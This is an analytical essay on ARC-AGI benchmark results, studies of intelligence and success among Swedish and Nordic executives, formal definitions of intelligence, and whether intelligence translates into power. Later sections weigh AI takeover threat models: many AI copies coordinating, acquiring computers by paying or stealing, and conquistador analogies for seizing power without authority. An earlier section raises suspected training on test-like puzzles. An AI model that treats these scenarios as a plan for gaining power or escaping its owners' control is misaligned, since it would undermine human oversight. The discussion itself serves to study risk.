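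Larger models took about a year to catch up. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the winners of the 2025 competition solved 24% of ARC-AGI-2. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 reached 37.6% at $2.20 a puzzle, and the company Poetiq reached 54% at $30 a puzzle by having Google's Gemini 3 Pro revise its answers repeatedly. By July 2026 Opus 5 had reached 90.4%.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small turn-based games. A player gets no instructions and must work out the controls, the rules and the goal by trying things. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people with no preparation solved all 135 games.

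ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, scores each level by dividing the number of actions a good human player took by the number the model took and squaring the result. At launch, the human figure came from the second-best of ten first-time players. If that person needed 10 actions and the model needed 20, the model gets 25% for the level, and if it needed 100, it gets 1%. It gets no bonus for using fewer actions than the person. A low score can therefore mean that the model failed, or that it succeeded but took many more actions than the person.

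The best model at launch, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, the blogger Alberto reports that over the next few months GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores

The two scores come from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to a task. A harness gives the model the current state of the game, carries out the moves the model picks, and controls what information from earlier turns remains available to the model.

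ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. This harness carries forward only the notes the model saves, so any reasoning that isn't in the notes is lost. The model scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses memory features that OpenAI built for its own models. This harness keeps the model's reasoning from one turn to the next and condenses a long game into a shorter record.

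Remembering the game also cut the cost of the test from $26,000 to about $19,000. But saved reasoning can't fully explain the higher score. With reasoning switched off, Astra still scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter harness, compared with 35.2% on the Standard one, so much of the gain probably came from having a usable record of earlier moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against the popular comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because the two scores come from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, which is still a very large increase.

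Astra's 99.9% is fair by Chollet's rule, though one could suspect that OpenAI's memory features are another way of supplying skill. The rule, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, is that a harness is unfair if its makers designed it for the test or put knowledge of the test into it, but that general features available to all customers are acceptable. Astra's features contain no solutions to particular games. Hand-made harnesses show why Chollet makes this distinction. With one of them, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game that the harness's makers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. ARC Prize itself built a "Human Intelligence Harness", which contains as much human insight as its makers could put in, and the *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* gives its score on the public games as 95.3%.

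### What a high score shows

Before the launch, ARC Prize expected that machines would need many more actions than people even when they finished a game. But on the Provider Adapter harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The median is an easier standard than the second-best of ten, but it still means that Astra worked out the games with less trial and error than most of the roughly 500 ordinary members of the public ARC Prize tested. This is evidence against the claim that AI models only repeat what they have practised.

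One possible explanation is that Astra had been trained on something very similar. ARC Prize counts a model's actions within a game but not the experience it gained in training, whereas Chollet's formula counts both. If a company has trained its model on thousands of games in the same style, the model is like the third learner, who looks quick only because she knew so much beforehand. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) acknowledges that earlier versions of the test became easier to overfit as training data targeted them.

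There is some evidence that this has happened. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles. The Decoder compares the model's result with its score on Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than the older model in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning says this is consistent with training on games of that genre, although his test can't show what data Anthropic used. OpenAI developed Astra even later, so it could also have trained its model on similar puzzles. People may have played video games for years before taking the test, and their scores aren't adjusted for that.

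ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress but says it is "not claiming that it is AGI". It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and the games test a small part of that ability. Each game has fixed rules and a definite goal. Like the benchmarks behind the general factor in AI scores, the games don't test social competence, so the result could show at most that Astra is a capable reasoner that learns fast.

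### Whether bought skill is less dangerous

If a model's skill comes from enormous amounts of training, that may be a reason to worry less. OpenAI Five lost to ordinary players because they did things its practice hadn't prepared it for, and people trying to stop a dangerous system could do the same. Developers also get more warning, because a company has to decide to train for a skill and pay for the training, and it can test the model before releasing it. A system that learns quickly could pick up a new skill while in use, without its developers noticing.

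But skill does the same damage however someone acquired it. A forger who took thirty years to learn her trade can pass as many false banknotes as one who learned it in a month. Slow learning is also less of a handicap for a machine, because its developers can train it once and then copy the result, while every human forger has to start from the beginning. And a company with enough money can train its model in so many fields that few situations are new to it.

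The right answer depends on the harm in question. To break into a common kind of computer system, a model only needs to be skilled at that task already, and it can practise on plenty of published code. Holding on to power for years would mean facing opponents who study the system and change their methods, which would put a slow learner at a much greater disadvantage. OpenAI Five, for example, beat champions in a match but lost games to members of the public who had several days to work out its weaknesses.

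## Swedish chief executives: how far intelligence explains success

Chief executives also have to hold on to a position while rivals study them and change their methods. If this depended mostly on intelligence, the people who run the largest companies should be among the most intelligent in their country. Researchers can check this in Sweden, unlike in most countries, because the military used to test almost every young man at 18 and the state keeps records of what people earn and who runs which company.

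Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018), in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, combined these records for 1.3 million men born between 1951 and 1978. About 26,000 of them were chief executives at some point between 2004 and 2010. The study uses three traits that the military measured when the men were 18: cognitive ability, "noncognitive ability" and height. The cognitive score came from four tests of reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding. The noncognitive score came from an interview with a psychologist, and was higher for men who were outgoing, persistent, emotionally stable and willing to take responsibility. Because the men were measured at 18, their later success in business could not have raised their scores.

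The interview score is the closest thing in these records to a measure of social competence. It is imperfect because conscripts also scored higher for being calm and persistent, and the psychologist never saw them lead a team or close a deal.

Only 148 of the men ran a large company, defined as one with assets of more than 10 billion kronor (about $1.3 billion). The median man in this group scored higher than 83% of the population on cognitive ability and higher than 92% on the interview, and he was taller than 74%. Fewer than one in five were in the top 5% for cognitive ability. Adams and colleagues combined the three traits, weighting each by how well it predicted that a man would become a chief executive. The interview score got 58% of the weight, cognitive ability 31% and height 12%. On this combined measure, the median large-company chief executive was in the top 5%.

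The table gives average scores for several groups. Both tests use a scale from 1 to 9, on which one point is about half a standard deviation.

| Group | Cognitive ability | Interview score | Height (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All men | 5.15 | 5.09 | 179.1 |
| Finance professionals | 6.32 | 6.21 | 180.7 |
| Lawyers | 6.66 | 6.13 | 180.7 |
| Engineers | 7.11 | 5.89 | 180.5 |
| Physicians | 7.49 | 6.37 | 181.0 |
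| Small-company chief executives | 6.02 | 6.14 | 180.3 |
| Large-company chief executives | 7.16 | 7.36 | 183.5 |

In the table, engineers and large-company executives have almost the same cognitive scores, but the executives' interview scores are about 0.7 standard deviations higher. This supports the remark that nerds don't run the world. Yudkowsky and Soares would count both scores as part of "the whole package", but a machine with only the engineers' strengths would lack the traits measured in the interview, which most distinguish these executives.

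Adams and colleagues conclude that the traits appear necessary but not sufficient for reaching the top. The evidence that they are not sufficient is strong. For every man who ran a large company, more than 100 men in lower-level corporate management had a better combination of traits than the median large-company chief executive. Some of these managers may not have wanted the top job. Adams and colleagues doubt that this explains so many cases, since the men had already chosen careers in management, and suggest that experience, connections and luck matter too.

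High cognitive ability, taken on its own, wasn't strictly necessary for running a large company. About one in twenty of the men who did so scored no better on the cognitive tests than an average conscript.

Executives in large companies earned about 12 times as much as the general population, and the three traits also account for only about a tenth of that premium. Family background doesn't fully explain the link between intelligence and income. Between brothers with the same level and field of education, a cognitive score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 7% more income. This comparison probably understates the benefit of intelligence, because clever people tend to get more education and the comparison leaves out the extra income that education brings.

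### What a partial effect predicts

The executives' fairly modest scores are what we should expect even if intelligence matters a good deal for getting to the top, as long as other things matter too, so the scores don't show that intelligence hardly matters.

Suppose that IQ and earnings have a correlation of 0.4 and that both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Real incomes have a long tail of very high earners, so one would use the logarithm of income. The top 0.1% of earners are on average 3.37 standard deviations above the mean in earnings. Multiplying this by the correlation of 0.4 puts their average IQ about 1.35 standard deviations above the mean. IQ has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so their average IQ is about 120, which is higher than only about 91% of people's.

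Under the same assumptions, a person with an IQ of 145 has about a 2% chance of being in the top 0.1% of earners, compared with about 0.04% for a person with an IQ of 100. The person with the higher IQ is therefore about fifty times as likely to get there. But only about one person in 740 has an IQ of 145 or more, so fewer than one in twenty of the top earners do.

If intelligence has a real but partial effect on income, top earners should therefore be moderately bright on average. If it had no effect, their average IQ would be 100. The 148 large-company executives averaged about one standard deviation above the population in cognitive ability, or an IQ of about 115, and the median man was in the top 0.1% for income. In the simple model, that would correspond to a correlation of about 0.3 between intelligence and income. The comparison is rough because chief executives are only some of the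 people who earn that much.

The same point applies to Grace's remark about Mensa. Mensa's members have an advantage in one of the things that lead to power, but may be ordinary in the rest.

### A plateau in Sweden, but not in Finland or Norway

In the model, average ability keeps rising with earnings all the way to the top. It should rise faster with each earnings percentile near the top, because the top percentiles are further apart in income. Average ability rises by about 0.1 standard deviations between the 50th and 60th percentiles of earners, and by about 0.4 between the 90th and 99th.

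Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, compared the conscription test scores of 59,000 Swedish men with their wages around the age of 40. The relationship was strong overall. But above about €60,000 a year, average ability levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them, even though they earned twice the average wage of the top 2–3%, according to Linköping University (2023), where Keuschnigg works.

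The simple model can't produce this result. Plotting ability against euros instead of percentiles would bend the line, because a few enormous salaries stretch the scale, but it would never make the line turn downwards.

Marko Terviö, an economist at Aalto University, checked whether the same thing happens in Finland. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023) also uses conscription tests and earnings between the ages of 35 and 45, and sorts men into earnings percentiles in the same way. Up to about the 90th percentile, his graph closely resembles the Swedish one. Above that, the Finnish line gets steeper. In the top 1% of Finnish earners, 29% had the highest possible score on the nine-point scale. In Sweden, the share with the highest score stopped rising at the 90th percentile and fell steeply above the 97th.

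The two studies found different patterns in different countries, and the method of sorting people doesn't explain why. Terviö tested other explanations, but the curve changed little when he used a more precise ability score, a shorter age range or earnings that left out income from running a business. The Finnish records replace wages in the top 1% with a single typical value, but that should make the relationship look flatter, not steeper. He calls the cause of the difference a mystery.

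One possible explanation for the flat top of the Swedish graph is how the men were selected. According to the study's rules, as quoted by the blog Wash Park Prophet (2023), 670,203 men joined the labour force between 1991 and 2003, and the researchers kept the 59,387 who had taken the compulsory test and had eleven years of records centred on the age of 40. Only about 590 of these were in the top 1%, whereas Terviö's most restricted sample has 336,000 men, with more than 3,000 in each percentile. Chance alone is unlikely to flatten the whole top tenth of the graph, but the rules may have excluded some kinds of high earner more than others, though nobody seems to have shown this.

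The use of wages may also distort the Swedish graph. Many rich people get much of their income from shares and other property. Bastani, Karlsson and Waldenström (2023), in *The different returns to cognitive ability in the labor and capital markets*, found that cognitive ability in Sweden predicts capital income almost three times as well as it predicts earnings from work. If the cleverest business owners pay themselves modest salaries and leave the profits in their companies, a study of wages will rank them too low. Terviö considers this possibility, but points out that Finnish business owners also have tax reasons to turn earnings into capital income, so it is unclear why only the Swedish graph would be affected.

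He also wonders whether motivation affected the Swedish scores. Swedish men took the test before military service began, and some never served, whereas Finnish men took it in their first weeks as soldiers. If future high earners in Sweden were especially likely to treat the test as a waste of time, their scores would be too low. That is possible, but he offers no evidence for it.

Later work has strengthened the case against a general plateau. Terviö, Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg repeated the analysis in Finland and Norway, with more than 350,000 men from each country. Their summary, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), reports very similar results in the two countries. Ability rose fastest among the highest earners, and the lowest scores were almost absent from the top 1%, but the top 1% averaged only about one standard deviation above the median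 earner. The studies differ on how steeply ability rises near the top, but in all three countries the top earners are clearly brighter than average and mostly not brilliant.

### How luck could produce a plateau

If the Swedish plateau is real, luck may be the reason. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.*, a blog post on the study, explains the plateau with a model by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu. They simulated people with different levels of skill going through repeated trials, in which each success made the next more likely. When this effect was strong, the people with the most successes were on average less skilled than those who had done moderately well.

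For example, this could happen in an imaginary town with 10 brilliant people and 1,000 fairly bright ones. Five of the brilliant people and ten of the fairly bright ones earn good salaries through skill, so a third of the people with good salaries are brilliant. An enormous salary takes a lucky break, such as joining a tiny company that later becomes huge, and one person in fifty gets such a break whatever their ability. About 20 of the fairly bright people therefore get enormous salaries, and probably none of the brilliant ones do.

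Intelligence is still very useful in this town. A brilliant person has a 50% chance of getting a good salary through skill, compared with 1% for a fairly bright person. But intelligence doesn't affect who gets the lucky breaks. A plateau in the ability of top earners is therefore weak evidence that extra ability stops raising earnings, because the graph only shows how clever people are at each wage. To find out what intelligence does for people, one has to compare what happens to people at different levels of intelligence.

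Luck can't be the whole explanation either. Finns and Norwegians presumably get lucky breaks about as often as Swedes, but there is no plateau in Finland or Norway.

### Whether more ability keeps helping at the extreme

Studies that compare the success of people with different levels of intelligence mostly find that more intelligence keeps helping. In the Finnish data, average earnings rise with cognitive ability across the whole range, and slightly faster near the top. A study of Finnish inventors by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, cited by Terviö, found that about 7% of the men with the highest score on a test of visual reasoning had become inventors, compared with less than 1% of those below the median.

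Swedish studies of this kind also show no level of intelligence above which pay stops rising. The review *Monetary Valuation of Children's Cognitive Outcomes in Economic Evaluations* describes an analysis of conscription records in which extra ability raised earnings most among the men with the lowest scores, and by a smaller, similar amount in each of the other groups. Adams and colleagues looked for a point at which intelligence might become a handicap for chief executives. They divided the top scorers into four groups, each about 1% of the population, and found that pay kept rising roughly linearly.

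The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth followed people further up the scale, Americans who had scored in about the top 1% for their age on a mathematics test at 13. *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014) reports that those who had scored at the level of one child in 10,000 later did much better than those who had only just qualified. They were more likely to earn a doctorate or similar degree, publish scientific or literary work, get tenure at a research university or obtain a patent.

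But these are mostly academic and technical achievements, which one would expect from a capable reasoner. They don't show that the top children became better at running companies or winning elections. The children may also have benefited from the attention that an exceptional score brings.

Matt Brown, Jonathan Wai and Christopher Chabris looked at a wider set of outcomes in *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (2021), including education, work, health and social life. They used four long-running studies of about 48,000 people in the United States and Britain, and found no level of ability above which more of it stopped being useful or became harmful. However, many of the links between ability and these outcomes were weak, and samples of ordinary people contain few of the extreme scorers that the study of precocious children was designed to find.

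### Two readings of the executives' scores

In his 2008 essay "Competent Elites", Yudkowsky described meeting chief executives, investors and other powerful people. He had expected them to be unimpressive but came away thinking they were visibly brighter and more alive than most people. "Hedge-fund people sparkle with extra life force," he wrote. If he was right, intelligence may do more for worldly success than the joke about nerds implies.

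Readers on Overcoming Bias, the blog where the essay appeared, objected that Yudkowsky was judging people by how impressive they seemed. One pointed out that charming investors and inspiring staff is a large part of a chief executive's job, and wrote that executives "are selected for their ability to appear smart". Others suspected that success had made these people confident, or that Yudkowsky had ignored all the equally clever people who never became powerful.

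The Swedish records support Yudkowsky's claim that large-company executives are brighter than most people, and they were already brighter at 18, before success could have affected them. But their greatest advantage was in the interview, where men scored well for the kind of energy and ease that impresses people at a party, which supports his critics. One reader proposed comparing executives with doctors, and in Sweden the doctors have higher cognitive scores. Someone in the same discussion remarked that the men at the gathering were unusually tall, and the Swedish large-company executives were also taller than other men, by more than four centimetres on average.

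However, Yudkowsky's acquaintances may have been cleverer than the Swedes. Adams and colleagues cite an estimate by Wai that 38.6% of the chief executives of America's 500 largest companies attended a university whose entry scores probably put them in the top 1% for ability. Only 17% of the Swedish executives were in the top 4%. Wealth and connections also help people get into selective universities, so attendance is an imperfect sign of intelligence, but the gap is large enough to suggest that Sweden may not be typical.

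The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman reach almost the opposite conclusion to Yudkowsky's in a 2022 essay, *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"*. They argue from the modest test scores of business and political leaders that intelligence helps only a little with long-term strategy. They say the world is hard to predict, so a cleverer planner's advantage shrinks quickly as the plan reaches further into the future. If so, a superhuman AI might be excellent at short, well-defined tasks without being much better than people at planning a takeover.

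Some of the Swedish results fit their view. Adams and colleagues followed executives who moved between companies and compared how they ran each one. The three traits explained hardly any of the differences in investment, debt, acquisitions or profits. Founders of family firms, who had to build a business and keep it going, scored slightly lower on average than executives hired to run companies outside their families.

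But the argument assumes that chief executives would score higher if intelligence were valuable, and the example with a correlation of 0.4 shows that they needn't. Their scores also rise steadily with company size, from 6.02 in the smallest companies to 7.16 in the largest, where strategic mistakes presumably cost the most. This could mean that boards think intelligence is useful for strategy, or only that clever people are better at winning promotion.

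The profit figures are no better as a test. Executives with higher cognitive scores ran slightly less profitable companies, perhaps because companies in trouble look harder for a clever replacement. A chief executive can also hire people who are better at analysis, so a company's strategy doesn't depend only on the chief executive's own intelligence. Barak and Edelman may still be right that the distant future is too unpredictable for cleverness to help much. To show this, they would need evidence about how well people of different ability plan, and the scores of people in powerful jobs are at best indirect evidence of that.

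### Beyond the human range

All these studies cover a narrow range of minds. Most of the evidence comes from men who took conscription tests in Sweden, Finland or Norway. The University of Amsterdam (2023), where Bol works, notes that the Swedish plateau may not hold for women, other countries or other kinds of ability. Even the precocious children were humans with human upbringings, who competed with other people for jobs that people had designed. It is easier to find out whether an AI system can run a business by letting one try than by drawing conclusions from these studies.

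The figures from Adams and colleagues show the danger of extending such results too far. The researchers calculate that a centimetre of height counts as much as 0.91 IQ points in the selection of chief executives. That may be a fair summary for men between about 165 and 195 centimetres tall. If it held without limit, a man three metres tall with an average IQ would be as likely to get the job as a man of average height with an IQ of 210. That prediction isn't credible, because a man that tall would have serious health problems.

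The value of intelligence could also change outside the measured range. Extra intelligence might stop helping because chance or a lack of information limits what any planner can do. It might also help far more than the human data suggest, because a much cleverer system could find options that no person has thought of, just as people set traps that no mouse has thought of. Anyone who uses the careers of Swedish managers to predict what such a system could do therefore needs a separate argument for one of these possibilities.

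## Stalin and Trevithick: whether intelligence is the same as power

Rulers have far more power than chief executives, and Patel built his May 2026 essay around them. Someone had asked him what intelligence is, and he said it is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel conceded that he had more or less defined intelligence as power, which would make Joseph Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived.

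He could define intelligence as skill at abstract reasoning instead, but the most powerful people aren't the best at it. Patel suspects that extreme power has even less to do with abstract reasoning than with height. In Sweden, cognitive scores predicted who became a chief executive better than height did, though companies choose chief executives very differently from how countries acquire dictators.

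Patel thinks games such as Go give people the wrong idea of power. Both players start with the same empty board, so the better reasoner usually wins. In the real world, power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the American government legitimate, and that government gives him a lot of authority.

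Patel's opposite example is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty. Britain in the 18th and 19th centuries had many people like Trevithick, and they helped it build an empire and outcompete other states. Patel expects something similar with AI. Automated firms would outcompete everyone else through ordinary capitalism, without any single AI outthinking humanity. He accepts that an AI could seek power, since a digital mind could in principle have whatever skills and drives Trump has. But companies are making AI smarter by training it on valuable tasks such as coding, and he thinks ability at those tasks isn't strongly linked to power.

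Trevithick's poverty shows that he lacked success, which isn't quite the same as lacking power. His engine changed more lives than most government ministers do, though he couldn't decide how people used it or collect much of the profit. His lack of control would be little reassurance if he had invented something that did harm no matter who controlled it.

### A formula for achieving goals

Patel's first definition is close to a well-known one by two AI researchers. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned the idea of achieving goals in a wide range of environments into a formula:

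Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Υ (upsilon) is the intelligence of an agent π, which is any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. μ is an environment, which returns an observation and a reward after each action. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum Σ covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never total more than 1.

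One of their example environments is a game in which someone repeatedly tosses two coins and the player guesses how many will land heads. The player keeps the coins after a correct guess. With fair coins, the best plan is to guess one head every time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and change the guess.

The term 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight. Each extra bit in the program halves the weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024 and one that takes 13 bits has a weight of 1/8,192. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, a person who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 will expect 10 next. A formula with fourth powers can produce 2, 4, 6, 8 and then 58, but 58 would be marked wrong in an intelligence test.

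Like Chollet's measure of learning efficiency, Υ depends on shortest programs, so nobody can calculate it exactly. But the formula is precise enough to show what is wrong with the inference about Stalin.

### A ruler and an outsider in three environments

In this framework, Stalin's army, secret police and office all belong to the environment, and the agent is only the rule by which he chose what to do. To compare him with a physicist, one has to imagine both in the same series of situations, starting with the same resources. History offers no such comparison, because Stalin had resources that the physicist never had.

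The inference also leaves out the words "across a wide range of domains". Suppose there are only three environments, weighted equally. In the first, the agent has to rise through a revolutionary party. In the second, it arrives in a foreign port with no money and has to build a business. In the third, it has to stop an epidemic.

| Agent | Revolutionary party | Foreign port | Epidemic | Average |
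|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.47 |
| Capable outsider | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.67 |

The ruler does as well as anyone could in the party but badly everywhere else. The outsider would never have led the country but is more intelligent by this definition. Anyone who judged the two only by what happened in the party would wrongly conclude that the ruler was more intelligent.

A defender of the Stalin example could reply that he succeeded in many domains, since under his rule the Soviet Union built steelworks, won a war and developed an atomic bomb. But these achievements all followed from one success, gaining control of the state, so we can't infer from them how he would have fared in the foreign port.

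Even that one success may have owed a lot to luck. V is an expected reward, an average over everything that might have happened, but only one of those outcomes occurred. Legg and Hutter illustrate the difference with a stranger who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" Anyone who says yes gets the note. After a dozen rounds an intelligent player will always say yes, but the stranger plans to shoot anyone who says yes in the thirteenth. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Luck may also decide a struggle for control of a party, since somebody will win even if all the contenders are equally able.

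The toy comparison's result depends on the weights, though. If the revolutionary party counted for more than about 56% of the total, with the rest split equally between the other two environments, the ruler would come out ahead. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Legg and Hutter's use of Occam's razor to justify their weights. Those weights also affect how closely Υ tracks power. Legg and Hutter say that even chess gets only a small weight because it takes a fairly long program to describe, and a parliament would presumably take a far longer one. An agent could therefore score very well on Υ while being hopeless at politics.

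Legg and Hutter's examples show the same emphasis. Deep Blue, the chess computer, would score lower than a very simple program that keeps a table of its actions and the rewards that followed, because the simple program can learn a little in almost any environment. They suggest that humans might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for handling information from human senses.

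Patel's choice between Stalin and the physicists leaves out a third option, which is to define intelligence by performance across many situations from equal starting positions. That definition doesn't make Stalin the cleverest person in history, but it supports Patel's larger claim that intelligence and power are different, because an agent's power depends on the environment it is actually in.

### Dividing by resources

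Another way to separate intelligence from power is to account for what an agent had to work with. According to the summary in *Seq Rerun Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, Yudkowsky proposed in October 2008 dividing a system's optimisation power by the resources it needed, or by the amount of earlier design work that went into it. Optimisation power is the ability to steer events towards outcomes that the system prefers and that would otherwise be unlikely. Muehlhauser and Salamon adopted the proposal in their 2012 paper on the intelligence explosion.

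Discounting for resources takes away most of Stalin's advantage. He achieved a great deal, but he used the labour of many millions of people, while Trevithick had very little to work with. The discount also explains why nobody calls evolution a genius for producing the eye, since evolution needed an enormous number of animals and a very long time.

Simply dividing achievements by resources can give odd results, however. Suppose a ruler with a million workers builds 100 bridges while an engineer with ten workers builds one. The engineer has built a thousand times as many bridges per worker. But the engineer would not build 100,000 bridges with the ruler's million workers, because the good sites would run out and directing a million people is a different job from directing ten. It is fairer to ask what each would do with the same workers.

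Legg and Hutter object to including limits on computing resources in the definition of intelligence, calling them "superfluous, or wrong". They say that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. They still think efficiency is an important goal for AI research.

Whether a measure of intelligence should discount for the resources a system uses hardly matters to how dangerous the system is. A system that needs a whole data centre to do what a person does with a notebook may count as unintelligent after the discount, but it can still use its full ability if its owners can pay for a hundred data centres.

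### How much of power is intelligence

The definitions don't establish how much intelligence contributes to power in practice. One of Patel's readers asked whether Trump would be more effective with ten more IQ points, and whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. The reader was suggesting that intelligence may strongly influence power even though charisma, the desire for power and a willingness to take risks also matter.

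Almost everyone would agree that a person with an IQ of 70 couldn't become president, so some intelligence is necessary. But more of it may not help once a politician has enough. If ten extra points made Trump pause to qualify his remarks, he might win fewer votes. Still, the reader is right that Patel's examples can't show intelligence to be unimportant. We would see the same examples if intelligence were one of four or five things a ruler needed, as the scores of Swedish executives also suggest.

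The same reader accepted Patel's emphasis on groups but didn't find it reassuring. The reader pointed out that a single AI is already a kind of group, because it can copy itself and pass on its memories, and that AI systems can communicate more easily with one another than with people. A longer reply by someone else, under a copy of Patel's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes thousands of nearly identical AIs that combine a great physicist's understanding with Trump's feel for people. Human groups need leaders partly because nobody has all the necessary abilities, but these AIs could each have all of them and pursue the same goals.

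Copies would avoid some of the costs of working together. A company spends a lot on contracts, managers and auditors because its staff have interests of their own, and copies of one model might need much less of this. But copies with different instructions may still end up working against each other. They would also share weaknesses, so a lie that fooled one would probably fool the rest, whereas a human conspiracy may include someone who has heard it before. Somebody also has to supply the computers that the copies run on. Until the copies can pay for computers or steal them, they depend on the kind of permission that Patel says power comes from.

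### Nations and their test scores

Patel supports his view of groups by citing the economist Garett Jones, who argues that a country's average IQ matters much more than a person's own. A person's IQ correlates only modestly with their income, Patel writes, but national IQ correlates strongly with how well nations do. His explanation is that intelligence benefits other people too. Members of smarter societies cooperate more, save more, and can organise themselves to make things like semiconductors.

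In *Hive Mind*, Jones also describes the link between national test scores and income per person as strong. He uses "strong" only for relationships like the one between people's IQ scores as teenagers and in middle age, where there are interesting exceptions but "only a fool would ignore the rule".

Critics mostly dispute what the link means. Rich countries have better schools, nutrition and medical care, all of which raise test scores, so wealth must cause some of the link. Average scores in many countries also rose during the twentieth century, much too fast for genetic change to explain. The data are also poor. The best-known lists of national IQs, by Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen, use small or unrepresentative samples for many countries and estimates from neighbouring countries for others. Institutions can matter enormously too. North and South Korea had the same population until 1945,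 and no difference in intelligence at that date could explain how much richer the South is now.

The national correlation should also be higher for a statistical reason. A person's income depends on many accidents, such as an illness or a lucky first job, and these mostly cancel out in an average over millions of people. The correlation between national averages could therefore be strong even if nobody's intelligence benefited anyone else. To show that people do benefit from each other's intelligence, Jones needs evidence that an extra point of average IQ raises a country's income by more than an extra point of one person's IQ raises that person's income, and that the IQ points are the cause.

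Patel doesn't need all of this to be true. Britain's engineers could build on one another's work whatever the country's average score was, and the cultural explanation of human dominance already implies that groups can do what no member could do alone. But Britain also had courts, banks and a navy, and most of the people who controlled them weren't engineers. If AI systems are like Trevithick, their work may give power to their owners and none to the systems.

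### Conquest without authority

In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, wrote an essay about three outsiders who gained power without having authority or trust, which should be very hard if those are where power comes from. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro had fewer than 200 men when he captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532. By 1513 Afonso de Albuquerque had seized a string of ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand Europeans.

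Kokotajlo thinks the conquistadors' technology was better than their enemies' but not overwhelmingly so. They had few guns, and local warriors could still kill a man in armour. He doubts that 500 of those warriors with Cortés's equipment and training would have conquered Mexico. He guesses that skill in strategy and diplomacy, gained from experience, made the difference. The Portuguese had been taking ports and building forts around Africa for over a hundred years, and Pizarro could learn from what Cortés had done. The Incas had no experience of people who would kidnap an emperor at a meeting.

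Native allies did most of the fighting in Mexico, and Kokotajlo estimates that they made up 98% of Cortés's army. The most important, the Tlaxcalans, were old enemies of the Aztecs. They could fight alongside Cortés without trusting him very far, because they thought he was useful against the Aztecs. In Peru, Pizarro took over existing authority. Many of Atahualpa's subjects kept obeying him after his capture, so by controlling Atahualpa, Pizarro controlled a good part of the empire.

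Both cases fit Patel's claim that power depends on getting people to cooperate. But they also show that an outsider can get this cooperation quickly, by joining one side in a quarrel or by capturing someone whom others already obey. The conquerors also started with some authority, because they claimed to speak for a distant king. Kokotajlo says this may have been crucial in getting Cortés and Pizarro a hearing.

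Several of Kokotajlo's readers thought he had underrated disease. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed many people, including the new emperor. In Peru an epidemic, probably also smallpox, seems to have killed the Inca emperor a few years before Pizarro arrived, and two of his sons then fought a civil war. Before he read the histories, Kokotajlo predicted in *Predictions questions about conquistadors* that he would find disease important in Peru mainly because it reduced the number of native troops and started the war. He argues that the empires would have been far stronger than the invaders even after losing nine-tenths of their strength. One critic replied that a society that has lost nine-tenths of its people no longer has a working chain of command.

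Disease can't explain Afonso's victories, because the peoples around the Indian Ocean had lived with the same diseases as Europeans. But his case is also the least dramatic, because he took ports, which a navy can supply and defend, rather than whole empires. Kokotajlo once limited his conclusion to times of chaos, but dropped that limit after reading three long books on the subject.

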